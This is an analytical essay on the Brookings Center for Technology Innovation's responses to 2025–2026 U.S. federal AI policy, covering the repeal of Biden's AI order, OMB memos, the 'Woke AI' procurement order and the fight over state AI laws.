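# How the Brookings Center for Technology Innovation responded to the Trump administration's AI policy in 2025

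## The repeal of the Biden AI order and the center's first reading of it

The Center for Technology Innovation (CTI) is part of Governance Studies, a research program at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. According to Brookings' *Center for Technology Innovation* page, it publishes research "to inform public debate and policymaking on technology innovation". Its director, Nicol Turner Lee, is a sociologist who works on technology and social justice. She launched the center's AI Equity Lab in 2023. Brookings' *Nicol Turner Lee* profile also lists a seat on the AI safety board that the Department of Homeland Security convened, so she had first-hand knowledge of some of the Biden administration's work on AI policy.

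Brookings takes no institutional position on policy, and each publication reflects only its authors' views. Turner Lee (2025), in *Written Testimony of Nicol Turner Lee*, told a House Oversight subcommittee that she was speaking in her individual capacity. "The center's response" therefore refers to separate work by people who did not always agree.

Technology companies help fund Brookings. Brookings' *Honor Roll* (2026), which covers July 2024 to June 2025, lists Amazon as giving between $500,000 and $999,999, Meta between $250,000 and $499,999, and Microsoft between $100,000 and $249,999. A later contributor list from Brookings (2026) shows that Amazon and Google.org, Google's charitable arm, each gave between $500,000 and $999,999 in the second half of 2025. Neither list shows how much of this money reached CTI, but the potential conflict of interest is clear. Brookings' *AI policy directions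 in the new Trump administration* (2024), a forecast from just after the 2024 election, disclosed that Microsoft and Google were unrestricted donors, and it discussed both the antitrust scrutiny of a Microsoft deal and the growth of Waymo, Google's sister company.

### What the order required and what the repeal ended

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI, on October 30, 2023. Frazier (2025) pointed out in *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* that much of the order concerned reducing risk. The article appeared in Lawfare, a legal publication that cooperates with Brookings but is separate from CTI. The order required leading AI companies to share the safety test results of their most powerful systems with the federal government, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden's Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). It also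 directed the Commerce Department to write reporting rules for large models and the computing clusters behind them.

The order led to binding guidance on the government's own AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that tells agencies how they may use and buy the technology. The guidance required agencies to reduce unfair disparities in the systems they ran, while the order only urged private companies to take bias, privacy and worker safety seriously.

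President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, hours after taking office. *Trump rescinds Biden's executive order on AI safety* (2025), an Associated Press report in The Philadelphia Inquirer, called this a "symbolic mark". That is only partly right, because the revocation immediately ended the duty to hand over safety tests and stopped rulemaking that agencies had proposed but not finished. But agencies had already completed much of the work that the order assigned. Shaundra Watson of the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, told the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the finished reports and recommendations would probably stand unless agencies chose to replace them.

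The AI Safety Institute, a testing body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), initially remained in place after the repeal, as did a Homeland Security safety framework, according to Mondaq. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI, predated the Biden AI order and never depended on it; *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) lists it as still in effect. A separate order from Biden's last days in office had set aside more federal land for AI data centers, and Trump told reporters that he would like to see such land opened up, Michigan Public (2025) reported.

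The repeal by itself left the OMB guidance in force. A second order, Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, changed that. It required officials to review everything that agencies had done under the Biden AI order and "suspend, revise, or rescind" whatever stood in the way of the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. FedScoop's *Trump orders review of Biden admin's AI work* reported that Trump specifically ordered a revision of the OMB guidance and gave White House officials 180 days to write an action plan.

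### The AI Action Plan and the Brookings roundtable

The White House published the AI Action Plan, "Winning the Race", on July 23, 2025, after receiving more than 10,000 public comments. According to CSET, a Georgetown University research center, it was written by science adviser Michael Kratsios, AI and crypto adviser David Sacks, and Marco Rubio, who was both secretary of state and national security adviser. The plan's three pillars are innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. It lists actions for federal agencies and places no binding obligations on AI developers. Trump signed three executive orders the same day. One, the Woke AI order, sets conditions on the language models that agencies buy. Another promotes the export of complete packages of American AI technology, and the third speeds up federal permits for data centers.

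Brookings responded on July 31 with *What to make of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan* (2025), a collection of 14 comments by 15 people, each a few paragraphs long, with no joint statement. Turner Lee wrote one comment alone and another with Judy Wang. Cameron Kerry and Darrell West also belong to CTI, according to the center's page, and Stephanie Pell, Chinasa Okolo and Tom Wheeler have published through it. Aaron Klein, who wrote with Jude Poirier, works in Brookings' Economic Studies program, Mark Muro in Brookings Metro, and Landry Signé in Global Economy and Development. The collection gives no affiliations, so the views of the remaining contributors (Sorelle Friedler, Raj Korpan, Ivan Lopez and Niam Yaraghi) are best attributed to them individually. Opinions of the plan varied widely. Yaraghi called it "forward-looking" and thought it got many things right, while Korpan saw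 a "troubling shift" away from accountable AI.

### The forecast of November 2024

On November 14, 2024, nine days after the election, Brookings published *AI policy directions in the new Trump administration*, which made predictions specific enough to check.

The repeal of the Biden AI order was easy to predict because Trump had promised it. For the OMB guidance, the forecast allowed for either cancellation or a revision that would put less weight on risk or climate effects. The administration revised the guidance in April 2025. The climate prediction came true in the AI Action Plan instead, which called for removing references to climate change, misinformation and diversity from federal AI frameworks, as Turner Lee noted in the roundtable. The forecast also included a more hands-off approach by regulators. Turner Lee expected the Action Plan to narrow the reach of the Federal Trade Commission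 (FTC), and Klein and Poirier wrote that the administration had dismantled the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the credit-scoring company FICO.

The article predicted that Trump could help pass federal legislation overriding the state AI rules most harmful to American competitiveness. Trump did try to override state rules, but Congress rejected a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, as *Regulating AI* (2026) recounts, and in December 2025 he turned to an executive order instead. The article described the state laws as well-intentioned but liable to form a costly patchwork, whereas ten months later Turner Lee told Congress that the states were "laboratories of democracy" filling a gap that Washington had left. Neither text alone can be taken as the center's view.

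The antitrust prediction is harder to judge. The article called it certain that Trump would replace Lina Khan, the FTC's combative chair, and likely that AI companies would find it easier to buy one another. Khan did leave. Wheeler's complaint in the roundtable that the AI Action Plan contained no domestic competition policy also fits the prediction, though that omission is weak evidence about which mergers officials will block. There was reason to doubt the prediction from the start. In a CSET newsletter written a week after the Brookings forecast, Friedland (2024) recalled that the first Trump administration had launched cases against Google and Facebook, and that Vice President-elect JD Vance had expressed support for Khan.

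The article predicted more federal support for driverless cars, probably with advice from Elon Musk. In April 2025 the Transportation Department announced a framework that eased crash reporting and widened exemptions from safety standards. The article also correctly predicted that the military would use AI more and work more closely with American companies. The clearest sign came later, when the Wall Street Journal reported that the Defense Department had used Anthropic's Claude, through a contract with Palantir, in the operation that captured the Venezuelan president Nicolás Maduro. A later Brookings study of federal AI adoption cites that report.

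The forecast is harder to defend on China. It predicted tougher competition, tariffs, further limits on exports of advanced chips, and, if the tariffs came, less chance of talks between the two governments about AI risks. Competition with China did become the organizing idea of the AI Action Plan, but there is little evidence about contact between the governments. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) found the administration still talking to Beijing through Treasury channels in May 2025, which shows that tariffs had not ended dialogue but reveals little about AI in particular.

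The record on chip exports is mixed. According to the same paper, the administration's early signals suggested that it would simplify export restrictions but keep them in place. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* reports that the administration then rescinded a Biden-era rule restricting chip exports. The AI Action Plan called for strong controls on semiconductor manufacturing, but according to an analysis in Just Security, the administration appeared to avoid steps that Beijing might resent, because it wanted to calm the trade conflict, secure a presidential visit and keep access to China's rare earths.

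That last explanation shows the main weakness in the November article's reasoning. The article treated tariffs and chip controls as parts of the same hard line, so it took more tariffs as a sign of more chip controls. In practice, a trade war gave the administration a reason to hold back the chip controls. The article did better on the controls' practical limits, warning that a black market in banned chips and remote access through cloud computing would weaken them under any president.

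### Continuity or a clean break

Kerry, a distinguished visiting fellow at CTI, reacted within days of the repeal, before Trump signed the January 2025 order. He told the IAPP that "a lot of the broad strokes" of the Biden AI order resembled the AI orders of Trump's first term. As examples, he cited agency plans to deploy AI that was trustworthy, safe, and protective of privacy and individual rights. He also doubted that the new administration would want advanced models to reach China or other hostile actors, and concluded that it had a difficult job ahead.

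The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, drew the opposite lesson from the same first-term record. In its analysis of the January 2025 order, it welcomed a return to Trump's earlier approach. It called Biden's approach "fundamentally fear-based" and said it treated AI mainly as a set of dangers to avoid. R Street pointed to a January 2020 OMB memo directing agencies to avoid needless regulation and reject any precautionary standard so high that the public would lose the benefits of AI.

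Both readings have support, because the first Trump administration treated the government's own use of AI differently from the regulation of private business. For government use, it wrote principles of trustworthiness that Biden's staff could build on, and Kerry's examples come from that work. It told agencies to hold back from regulating private business, the approach R Street wanted to restore. The first-term orders contain no real precedent for requiring private developers to send their safety test results to the federal government, which the repeal stopped on the first day. Kerry's comparison is sound for much of the Biden AI order, but not for that requirement.

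R Street's best argument was about legal authority. Congress had passed no general AI law, and the Biden White House had relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950s law meant to encourage production, to justify its approach. The R Street analyst thought this went well beyond the powers the statute gave the president. The same reasoning applied to the AI Safety Institute. If lawmakers wanted such a body, they should authorize it and define its powers. This objection does not depend on whether AI is dangerous, since someone could want every safety report the order demanded and still think Congress should have required it. Kerry's remark does not address this argument. Turner Lee came closer in September, when she asked Congress to legislate on privacy and consumer protection, but she wanted a law to increase regulation, whereas R Street wanted one to limit the executive branch.

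### The OMB memos of April 2025

The first real test of the two readings came in April, when OMB replaced both Biden-era memos on government AI. Memo M-25-21 covers how agencies use AI and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. R Street had hoped that the new OMB would start again from the 2020 memo. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025), published on May 8, makes the case that OMB kept most of Biden's structure. Brooke Tanner was probably its author, since the center's page credits her with a piece of that date. (The article gives April 15 as the day OMB issued the memos; they carry the date April 3, according to FedScoop.)

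According to the article, many requirements stayed in place. Agencies still need a chief AI officer, an internal governance board and an inventory of their AI uses. Before deploying a system with serious consequences for people, they must still test it and write an impact assessment. Afterwards, they must monitor it and allow for human intervention. Agencies can still waive some of these controls, as they could under Biden, but they must now disclose the waivers publicly.

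Several things did change:

- Biden's OMB had separate categories for AI that affects rights and AI that affects safety. The new memo merges them into one, "high-impact AI".
- The list of systems that count as high-impact no longer includes certain uses in election infrastructure, or the copying of a person's likeness without consent.
- The compliance deadline moved from December 1, 2024 to April 15, 2026.
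- Vendors may not train commercial models on non-public government data without the agency's explicit consent.
- Agencies should "maximize" their use of American-made AI.

The new deadline matters more than the article's tone suggests. Under Biden's memo, the safeguards should already have been working when Trump took office, but the April memo postponed them by more than a year. The article raises a related concern that OMB memos bind agencies but not contractors, so the purchasing rules have force only once they are written into procurement regulations or contracts.

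Other readers saw much more change. In a fact sheet quoted by the IAPP, the White House described the memos as a fundamental shift from the previous administration. Gordon Bitko of the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, told Fortune (2025) that the biggest difference was the approach to risk: under the new memos, failing to adopt AI at scale is considered a bigger danger than using it badly. Ellen Goodman argued in Tech Policy Press that most of the new purchasing memo was "a rejection of what came before". As she read it, the Biden administration had used the government's buying power to shape how companies build AI, while the new memo was almost entirely about getting systems faster, cheaper and on good terms for data and intellectual property. She made an exception for the rules against dependence on a single vendor, which OMB had strengthened.

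The fact sheet proves little, because a White House has an obvious motive to advertise a break with its predecessor. Goodman's objection is more serious, because she found a rupture in purchasing, and the Brookings article ended its discussion of purchasing by calling the continuity between the memos "more striking than the change". The case for continuity is much stronger for the memo on use. Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *5 points of bipartisan agreement on how to regulate AI*, compared that memo with Biden's for Brookings in August and reached much the same conclusion as the May article. They found that both administrations single out high-impact systems, set up lines of responsibility within agencies, forbid the use of such systems until protections are in place, require largely the same protections, and publish an inventory of uses. The 2024 inventory listed more than 1,700 uses, and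 agencies marked 227 of them, about 13 percent, as high-impact and therefore subject to the strictest rules.

The May article also suggested that the coming AI Action Plan might continue in the same spirit. That was a reasonable guess, but it turned out to be wrong. The plan credited the April memo with "reducing onerous rules" from the Biden years, and it was released together with the Woke AI order.

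Friedler and Selbst also identified two changes missing from the May article. One was that the April memo dropped the right Biden's memo gave people to be notified when a high-impact system affected them. Someone who loses a government benefit because software flagged the claim as fraud may now never learn that software was involved, which makes the decision hard to contest even though the right to human review formally remains.

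The other change is a narrower duty to address discrimination. Biden's memo had agencies reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination, harmful bias or less equity. The April memo covers only discrimination that other law already forbids. In a separate order, Trump had instructed the government to disregard disparate impact, the doctrine under which a practice can be illegal because it falls harder on a protected group, even if nobody intended it to. Friedler and Selbst regard that doctrine as central to AI. A model trained on lopsided data can treat groups differently without anybody having meant it to. The memo kept the duty to prevent unlawful discrimination while the administration was narrowing what it would count as unlawful.

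## The rule against "woke" AI and the dispute over bias

On July 23, 2025, three months after OMB's April memos narrowed agencies' duty to prevent discrimination, the administration issued two documents that set out its own account of what makes an AI system biased. The AI Action Plan directed NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its AI Risk Management Framework. The Woke AI order set rules for which language models agencies could buy.

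### What the order requires

The White House order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* sets two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to be "truthful in responding to user prompts seeking factual information or analysis", to prioritize "historical accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity", and to admit uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires models to favor no party and not to slant their answers toward "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them.

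That last exception gives vendors a practical way to comply, because the order directs OMB to let them disclose ideological judgments by sharing a model's system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), specifications or test results. Where practicable, agencies are to avoid demanding model weights, the numbers set during training. If a vendor breaks the contract's terms and does not fix the problem within a reasonable time, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the system.

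The administration justified the rule with three incidents. One major model changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers in images. Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people, though it made them for other races. A third gave the answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. The first incident matches the behavior that led Google to suspend Gemini's images of people in February 2024. Requiring historical accuracy is a reasonable response to that failure, but two of the three incidents involve images, and the order applies only to models that generate natural-language responses.

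The order's stated reason for acting through purchasing is that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but, as a buyer, must not pay for models that sacrifice accuracy to ideology. Trump went further at the signing, urging all American companies to join in "rejecting poisonous Marxism in our technology", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

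### Whether a model can be free of ideology

In the Brookings roundtable, Turner Lee said she thought the goal was nearly impossible. She argued that models learn from online text, which carries society's biases, and that developers add their own values and worldviews when they design the models. Models used in health, education, finance and employment also depend on differences between people to determine eligibility. She concluded that nobody is likely to find training data untouched by people's lived experience. Instead of "sanitized training datasets", which she feared would homogenize people, she wanted the government to fund more inclusive datasets and research on finding and reducing bias. She also argued that foreign customers will not buy American systems that they do not trust to be representative.

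This is a good argument against the AI Action Plan, which says that AI systems must be free from ideological bias and pursue objective truth. It works less well against the order, which bans only judgments that developers encode intentionally. An unintended slant that a model absorbs from the web does not obviously break that rule. The argument also complicates Turner Lee's own remedy, because whoever decides what an inclusive dataset contains has a worldview too. Perfect neutrality may be out of reach, but people can still measure bias and reduce it. The administration needs research on how to do this as much as Turner Lee does, since agencies cannot enforce a neutrality rule without a way to measure neutrality.

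### The evidence on hiring and credit

Brookings had published strong evidence for her first premise in April 2025. In *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening via language model retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington tested three openly available language models as résumé screeners. They used more than 500 résumés and more than 500 job descriptions across nine occupations, and gave the résumés first names associated with Black or white men or women. Each model converted the documents into lists of numbers and scored how closely each résumé matched a job. The researchers then tested whether one group's names appeared significantly more often among the best matches.

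White-associated names did better in 85.1 percent of the tests and Black-associated names in 8.6 percent. Men's names did better in 51.9 percent and women's in 11.1 percent. No test of the models favored Black men's names over white men's. These figures are shares of statistical tests, so they don't measure the size of the gap in any one test or how many people would lose an interview. The study also did not include human recruiters or the commercial software that employers buy.

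The models preferred white names without being told to, which fits Turner Lee's argument. But Wilson and Caliskan measured unequal treatment of people, whereas the order is mostly about political slant in what a model writes. The two sides of this dispute often use the word "bias" for different things. These meanings overlap in the order's account of DEI, which includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex". Under that wording, a model that marks down Black applicants is itself a problem. But the order would probably not cover a screening tool that returns only scores. Trump's separate instruction to disregard disparate impact also weakens the legal doctrine that best fits unintended discrimination.

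Klein and Poirier made a similar case about lending. They called the plan's goal of unbiased AI "laudable", but warned that AI relies on data collected over decades of discrimination. FICO, whose scores dominate consumer lending, uses AI in its scoring. They credited one regulator, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, for allowing the use of more than FICO scores in mortgage finance.

They said that language models had shown racial bias when assessing mortgages, and that this had probably helped keep the Black homeownership rate from rising for half a century. The second claim cannot be right as written, because language models able to assess a loan application have existed for only a few years. A more plausible worry is that past discrimination shaped the lending data and that a model trained on that data could repeat the pattern, which is a reason to test lenders' models now. The Woke AI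 order would not require such tests, because it covers what federal agencies buy and most mortgage lenders are private.

### Censorship, vagueness and the government as buyer

Every AI company decides what its systems may produce by choosing training data and filtering outputs, and it bases those decisions on law, social norms and its own goals. In the roundtable, Sorelle Friedler argued that the government should not make these choices for companies, whether by demanding content or by banning it. Her objection applies whether or not neutrality is possible. Companies can still decide badly, and Friedler gave an example from her own research, in which OpenAI's moderation system was likely to block even PG-rated superhero cartoons for violence.

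This principle is persuasive for regulating the public market but too broad for government purchasing. An agency that buys a chatbot to answer questions about benefits has to specify what the chatbot should say, and nobody would call that censorship. The Biden administration also used purchasing to influence how companies built AI, including how they dealt with discrimination. Friedler could reply that testing a system for unequal treatment is different from policing its opinions. That distinction is sound, but making it means accepting that the government may set some conditions, and the remaining disagreement is over which ones.

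The harshest of the center's responses was Brookings' *Trump's executive orders politicize AI* (2025), published on July 31. Its author was probably Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). The argument begins with vagueness. If "ideological bias" has no clear legal meaning, developers must guess what will satisfy officials, and officials can decide later what they meant. The author thought the administration had already exploited vague terms in this way, citing the FCC's use of its undefined "public interest" standard in reviewing the merger that involved CBS, a network Trump had sued. From there the article reaches its main charge, that the rule is censorship, comparable to China's requirement that AI outputs follow Communist Party ideology. It ends with cost: Google, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI can afford the legal risk, while start-ups may not. (Google,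 Meta and Microsoft are Brookings donors, as the article discloses.)

The complaint that the standards are "largely undefined" is only partly right, and the article's later phrase "unwritten ideological standards" is wrong. The order defines both principles and lists what it means by DEI: distorting facts about race or sex, manipulating racial or sexual representation in outputs, discrimination, and the "incorporation of concepts like critical race theory", unconscious bias and systemic racism. But it never defines "ideological dogmas", of which DEI is only one example. The list also leaves unclear whether a model "incorporates" systemic racism by explaining the idea to someone who asks, or whether a developer who corrects a skewed image generator is manipulating representation.

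The paper's best example of how much room this leaves for interpretation is a set of letters from Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta. Bailey wrote because their chatbots had ranked Trump last of five presidents on antisemitism, which he treated as a departure from objective fact. He was a state official and was not applying the federal order, so the letters don't show how federal agencies will behave, but a federal official could read "truth-seeking" in the same way.

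The First Amendment charge is weaker than the article suggests, because the government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator. In *National Endowment for the Arts v. Finley* (1998), the Supreme Court upheld a law requiring a federal agency to consider "general standards of decency" when awarding arts grants. The Court reasoned that imprecise standards do less constitutional harm when the government acts as a patron. This reasoning also answers much of the vagueness argument. The article cites a 2015 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia against vague laws, but that case concerned prison sentences, where the Court demands far more precision. China's rules, unlike the order, regulate the chatbots that companies offer to the public.

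Critics have a precedent too. In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International* (2013), the Court struck down a rule that made groups receiving federal AIDS money adopt a policy opposing prostitution. The government may decide what its own program pays for, but it may not use the money to control what recipients say elsewhere. The First Amendment case against the order therefore depends largely on whether a vendor can sell agencies a separately configured model. If it can, the order looks like an ordinary product specification. The case becomes much stronger if the vendor has to retrain the one model that everybody uses, or if an agency punishes it for what its public chatbot says. Trump's appeal to "all American companies" would help a plaintiff argue that the order was meant to reach beyond the models agencies buy.

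The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, worried that companies would quietly steer their models toward answers the administration likes, for example by instructing them to deny the effects of climate change. A hidden instruction like that would break the order's rule against encoded judgments. But a court might never see the case, and the officials responsible for enforcing the rule would be the ones the company was trying to please.

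### What NIST changed

NIST has been slow to revise its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). The online edition carries a notice that a revision is in progress and that the Action Plan ordered the three deletions, but the posted text still lists "workforce diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility" as a priority for organizations managing AI risk.

Turner Lee expected the change to eliminate NIST's work on reducing bias, but the instruction is narrower. It names three topics, and harmful bias is not one of them. The framework's passage on workforce diversity is about who manages AI risks, and the framework covers harmful bias separately, as part of fairness. NIST could still cut more than it was told to. The framework is voluntary, but the Energy Department now expects its AI vendors to follow it, so a revision could affect them.

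### What vendors have had to do

OMB issued its instructions on December 11, 2025, three weeks after the order's deadline. The memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), repeats both principles but drops the words "such as DEI". For every language model they buy, agencies must request an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way for users to report outputs that break the principles. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies. The memo expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

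An agency that wants more assurance can ask about system prompts, content filters and changes made to satisfy foreign regulators. It can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as "prompt pairs", which ask a model matching questions about opposing political positions and compare the answers. OMB set no passing score, but it told agencies to make compliance a condition of payment, so that they could end a contract if a vendor refused to correct a violation.

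The basic package adds little work for a company that builds models, since large developers publish most of it anyway. The July 31 article's warning about start-ups therefore seems overstated, at least for simple purchases. It applies better to small resellers, which must supply documents about a model they did not build. Vought acknowledged that what they can obtain depends on how willing the developer is to cooperate.

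Agencies then wrote quite different rules. The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), a letter to contracting officers dated May 8, is one of the stricter versions. A vendor's system must not "systematically favor or disfavor any political party, ideology, or viewpoint" by default. The vendor must test for ideological and demographic bias, recheck compliance every year, and fix material problems at its own expense. If the vendor does not comply, the department can withhold payment or suspend parts of the system. Contracts for running the national laboratories are exempt for now.

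Turner Lee's argument is stronger against the Energy clause than against the order itself. The clause prohibits even unintended systematic slant, so a vendor can break it just by training a model on ordinary web text. But it also requires tests for demographic bias, which is close to what she had asked for.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs purchasing programs used across the government, revised its requirements more than once. Its March 2026 draft asked contractors to make "commercial efforts" to ensure compliance and named DEI as a prohibited dogma. The June draft dropped DEI but required contractors to "ensure" compliance, as Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) explained to their law firm's clients in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. GSA could also run unannounced tests without revealing its benchmarks beforehand.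 Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to the draft, according to Will (2026), in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*, so even large firms evidently found the legal risk hard to absorb.

GSA then softened the clause. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that the final version calls for "reasonable efforts" to make a model accurate and objective, and leaves out the ban on partisan or ideological judgments. It caps what a vendor can owe for decommissioning at 25 percent of the affected order. The government may still test for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend a model at any time. The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and formal rulemaking is to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

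Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, greeted the final version with "Hallelujah". She told Will (2026) that the changes reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing models for bias but said she did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. So the July 31 article's complaint about vagueness still applied to the final clause fourteen months later, even though GSA had removed most of the language it was about.

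The Pentagon issued its own guidance on October 20. Harper (2026) reported in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the guidance makes compliance mandatory but gives buyers template language they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company selling the same model across the government may therefore have to make only reasonable efforts at objectivity for GSA, while the Energy Department can withhold payment over an unintentional slant.

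## Safety, consumer protection and the fight over state AI laws

The Woke AI order covers only the models that federal agencies buy. States write most of the new rules for the AI that employers, lenders and landlords use, and in May 2025 House Republicans tried to suspend those rules for ten years.

### The moratorium and the case for one national rule

The state AI moratorium, a provision of the 2025 budget bill, would have stopped states, cities and counties from enforcing laws that regulate AI models, AI systems or "automated decision systems". Frazier and Thierer (2025), in their R Street Institute guide *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, quoted the definition of an automated decision system: any process derived from machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to materially influence or replace a human decision.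 Read literally, the definition is broad enough to include an ordinary credit score.

The text exempted state laws that made AI easier to deploy and laws that treated AI the same way as other technology doing a comparable job. So a state could still punish a lender for discriminating, whatever software the lender used, but it could not require impact assessments only from lenders that used AI.

Turner Lee and Josie Stewart, a research assistant at Brookings, responded on May 14, the day the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the provision. In Brookings' *States are legislating AI, but a moratorium could stall their progress* (2025), they noted that state legislators had introduced nearly 700 AI bills in 2024, in both Republican and Democratic states. Colorado had passed the broadest law, then due to take effect in February 2026. It aimed to prevent discrimination by systems that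 help decide who gets a job, a loan, housing or medical care. Most other states had legislated more narrowly, and more than half had passed laws on deepfakes.

Turner Lee and Stewart agreed that Congress should set national standards. They objected to removing state laws before Congress acted, while federal agencies were losing their independence and the administration showed little interest in consumer protection. They wrote that a blanket ban "would halt oversight on privacy and civil rights".

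That goes too far, given the moratorium's exceptions. Some of their examples of state enforcement relied on general laws that the moratorium would have left in force. For instance, New Jersey's attorney general had issued guidance that the state's discrimination law covers automated tools. The main loss would have been rules that apply before anyone is harmed, such as New York City's requirement that employers audit AI screening tools and tell applicants about them.

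Frazier and Thierer thought a patchwork of state laws was the greater danger. They counted more than 1,000 AI bills in the first five months of 2025, most of them in the states. Two bills, in New York and Illinois, would each have set their own reporting rules and required regular outside audits, and the cost would have been hardest on small developers. They also pointed out that Congress had often overridden the states to protect a national market, as it did for airlines in 1978 and internet taxes in 1998.

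The number of bills overstates the problem, because most bills never become law. Turner Lee later wrote that just over 100 measures were enacted in 2025, and she and Stewart had described how the governors of Virginia and California vetoed broad AI bills, partly because they feared for innovation or doubted the evidence. The precedents for the moratorium also vary in how well they fit. Federal rules on drugs and medical devices, another of Frazier and Thierer's examples, override state rules because a federal safety standard replaces them, but the moratorium offered no such standard. The ban on discriminatory internet taxes is a closer match, but it doesn't reduce anyone's protection from faulty products.

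The center had itself published a version of R Street's argument. The November 2024 forecast suggested that Congress could pass "negative laws", which bar states from legislating but set no federal rules instead. The moratorium was of this kind, although it covered far more state laws than the forecast had suggested. Turner Lee and Stewart did not mention the forecast.

House Republicans had put the moratorium in a budget bill because such bills need only a simple majority in the Senate. Senate Republicans then tied it to federal money for internet infrastructure, according to Duffy's CNN report, *US Senate votes to strike controversial AI regulation moratorium*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican who had first supported it, co-sponsored the amendment. She had come to fear that the moratorium would weaken protections for children,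 creators and conservative groups, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*.

Turner Lee told Congress in September that the vote indicated "broad support for allowing states to regulate AI". It showed that hardly any senator would defend this particular ban, but a senator could vote to remove it and still want federal law to override some state rules. The amendment's other sponsor, the Democrat Maria Cantwell, said that removing the moratorium would let senators work together on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

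### Preemption after the Senate vote

The AI Action Plan revived the idea three weeks later in a weaker form. It suggested that federal AI money should not go to states with "burdensome AI regulations". Turner Lee objected that nobody could tell which laws counted as burdensome, so legislators might drop consumer protections rather than risk losing the money. She asked Congress to reconsider the condition.

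Republican leaders tried again that autumn through the annual defense bill. House Majority Leader Steve Scalise conceded in early December that the bill "wasn't the best place" for the measure, Reason (2025) reported. On December 11 Trump signed an executive order instead. It created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and took steps to withhold broadband money from states whose laws the administration considers "onerous", according to *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, a critique published the next day by the think tank CSIS. The order spares laws on child safety, data centers and the states' own use of AI, according to the Platte Institute's *Research Note*.

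Turner Lee's complaint about vagueness applies to "onerous" as much as to "burdensome". Laws against algorithmic discrimination look especially exposed, because Trump's order objects to state laws that make companies "embed ideological bias within models", as quoted by the law firm Covington. In Nextgov/FCW's *Trump plans to sign order preempting state AI laws*, Thierer defended the order as the product of White House frustration with a Congress he called "a dysfunctional mess". That explains why Trump acted alone, but a president cannot cancel a state law by executive order or take on powers that belong to Congress. The task force has to persuade judges, and the threat to funding works only on states that need the money more than they want the law.

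In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would set national rules and override some state ones. The Washington Legal Foundation (WLF, 2026) thought any such law would need a bipartisan compromise. Hashim wrote in *The best AI bill yet may not get far* that House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a victory before the midterm elections, and that Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical too. On November 16, in the Center for Data Innovation's *Congress Has Two Very Different Bipartisan Paths on AI*, Daniel Castro still described the direction of federal AI policy as a choice facing Congress.

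Brookings had by then published a compromise. Beier and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress must pass a new federal law on AI governance*, proposed that federal law alone should govern the risks of biological weapons and cyberattacks, while states kept their consumer protection, privacy and liability laws. This would preserve most of what Turner Lee wanted to protect and spare developers 50 sets of rules on the most serious risks. One gap in the proposal is that they name loss of human control over AI as a third risk for federal standards but omit it from the list of subjects that only the federal government would regulate.

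### Turner Lee's testimony and the regulators

Turner Lee argued most fully for consumer protection in her House testimony on September 17, 2025. An industry witness at the same hearing took a contrasting position, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Lawmakers Warned of Risks in Chilling State AI Regulation* (2025).

She began with existing federal laws on fair housing, equal access to credit, credit reporting and job discrimination, which apply whether a person or a program makes the decision. Frazier and Thierer had used the same point to argue that a moratorium would not leave a legal vacuum. The two sides largely agreed on which existing laws applied, but disagreed on whether anyone would enforce them and whether they were enough.

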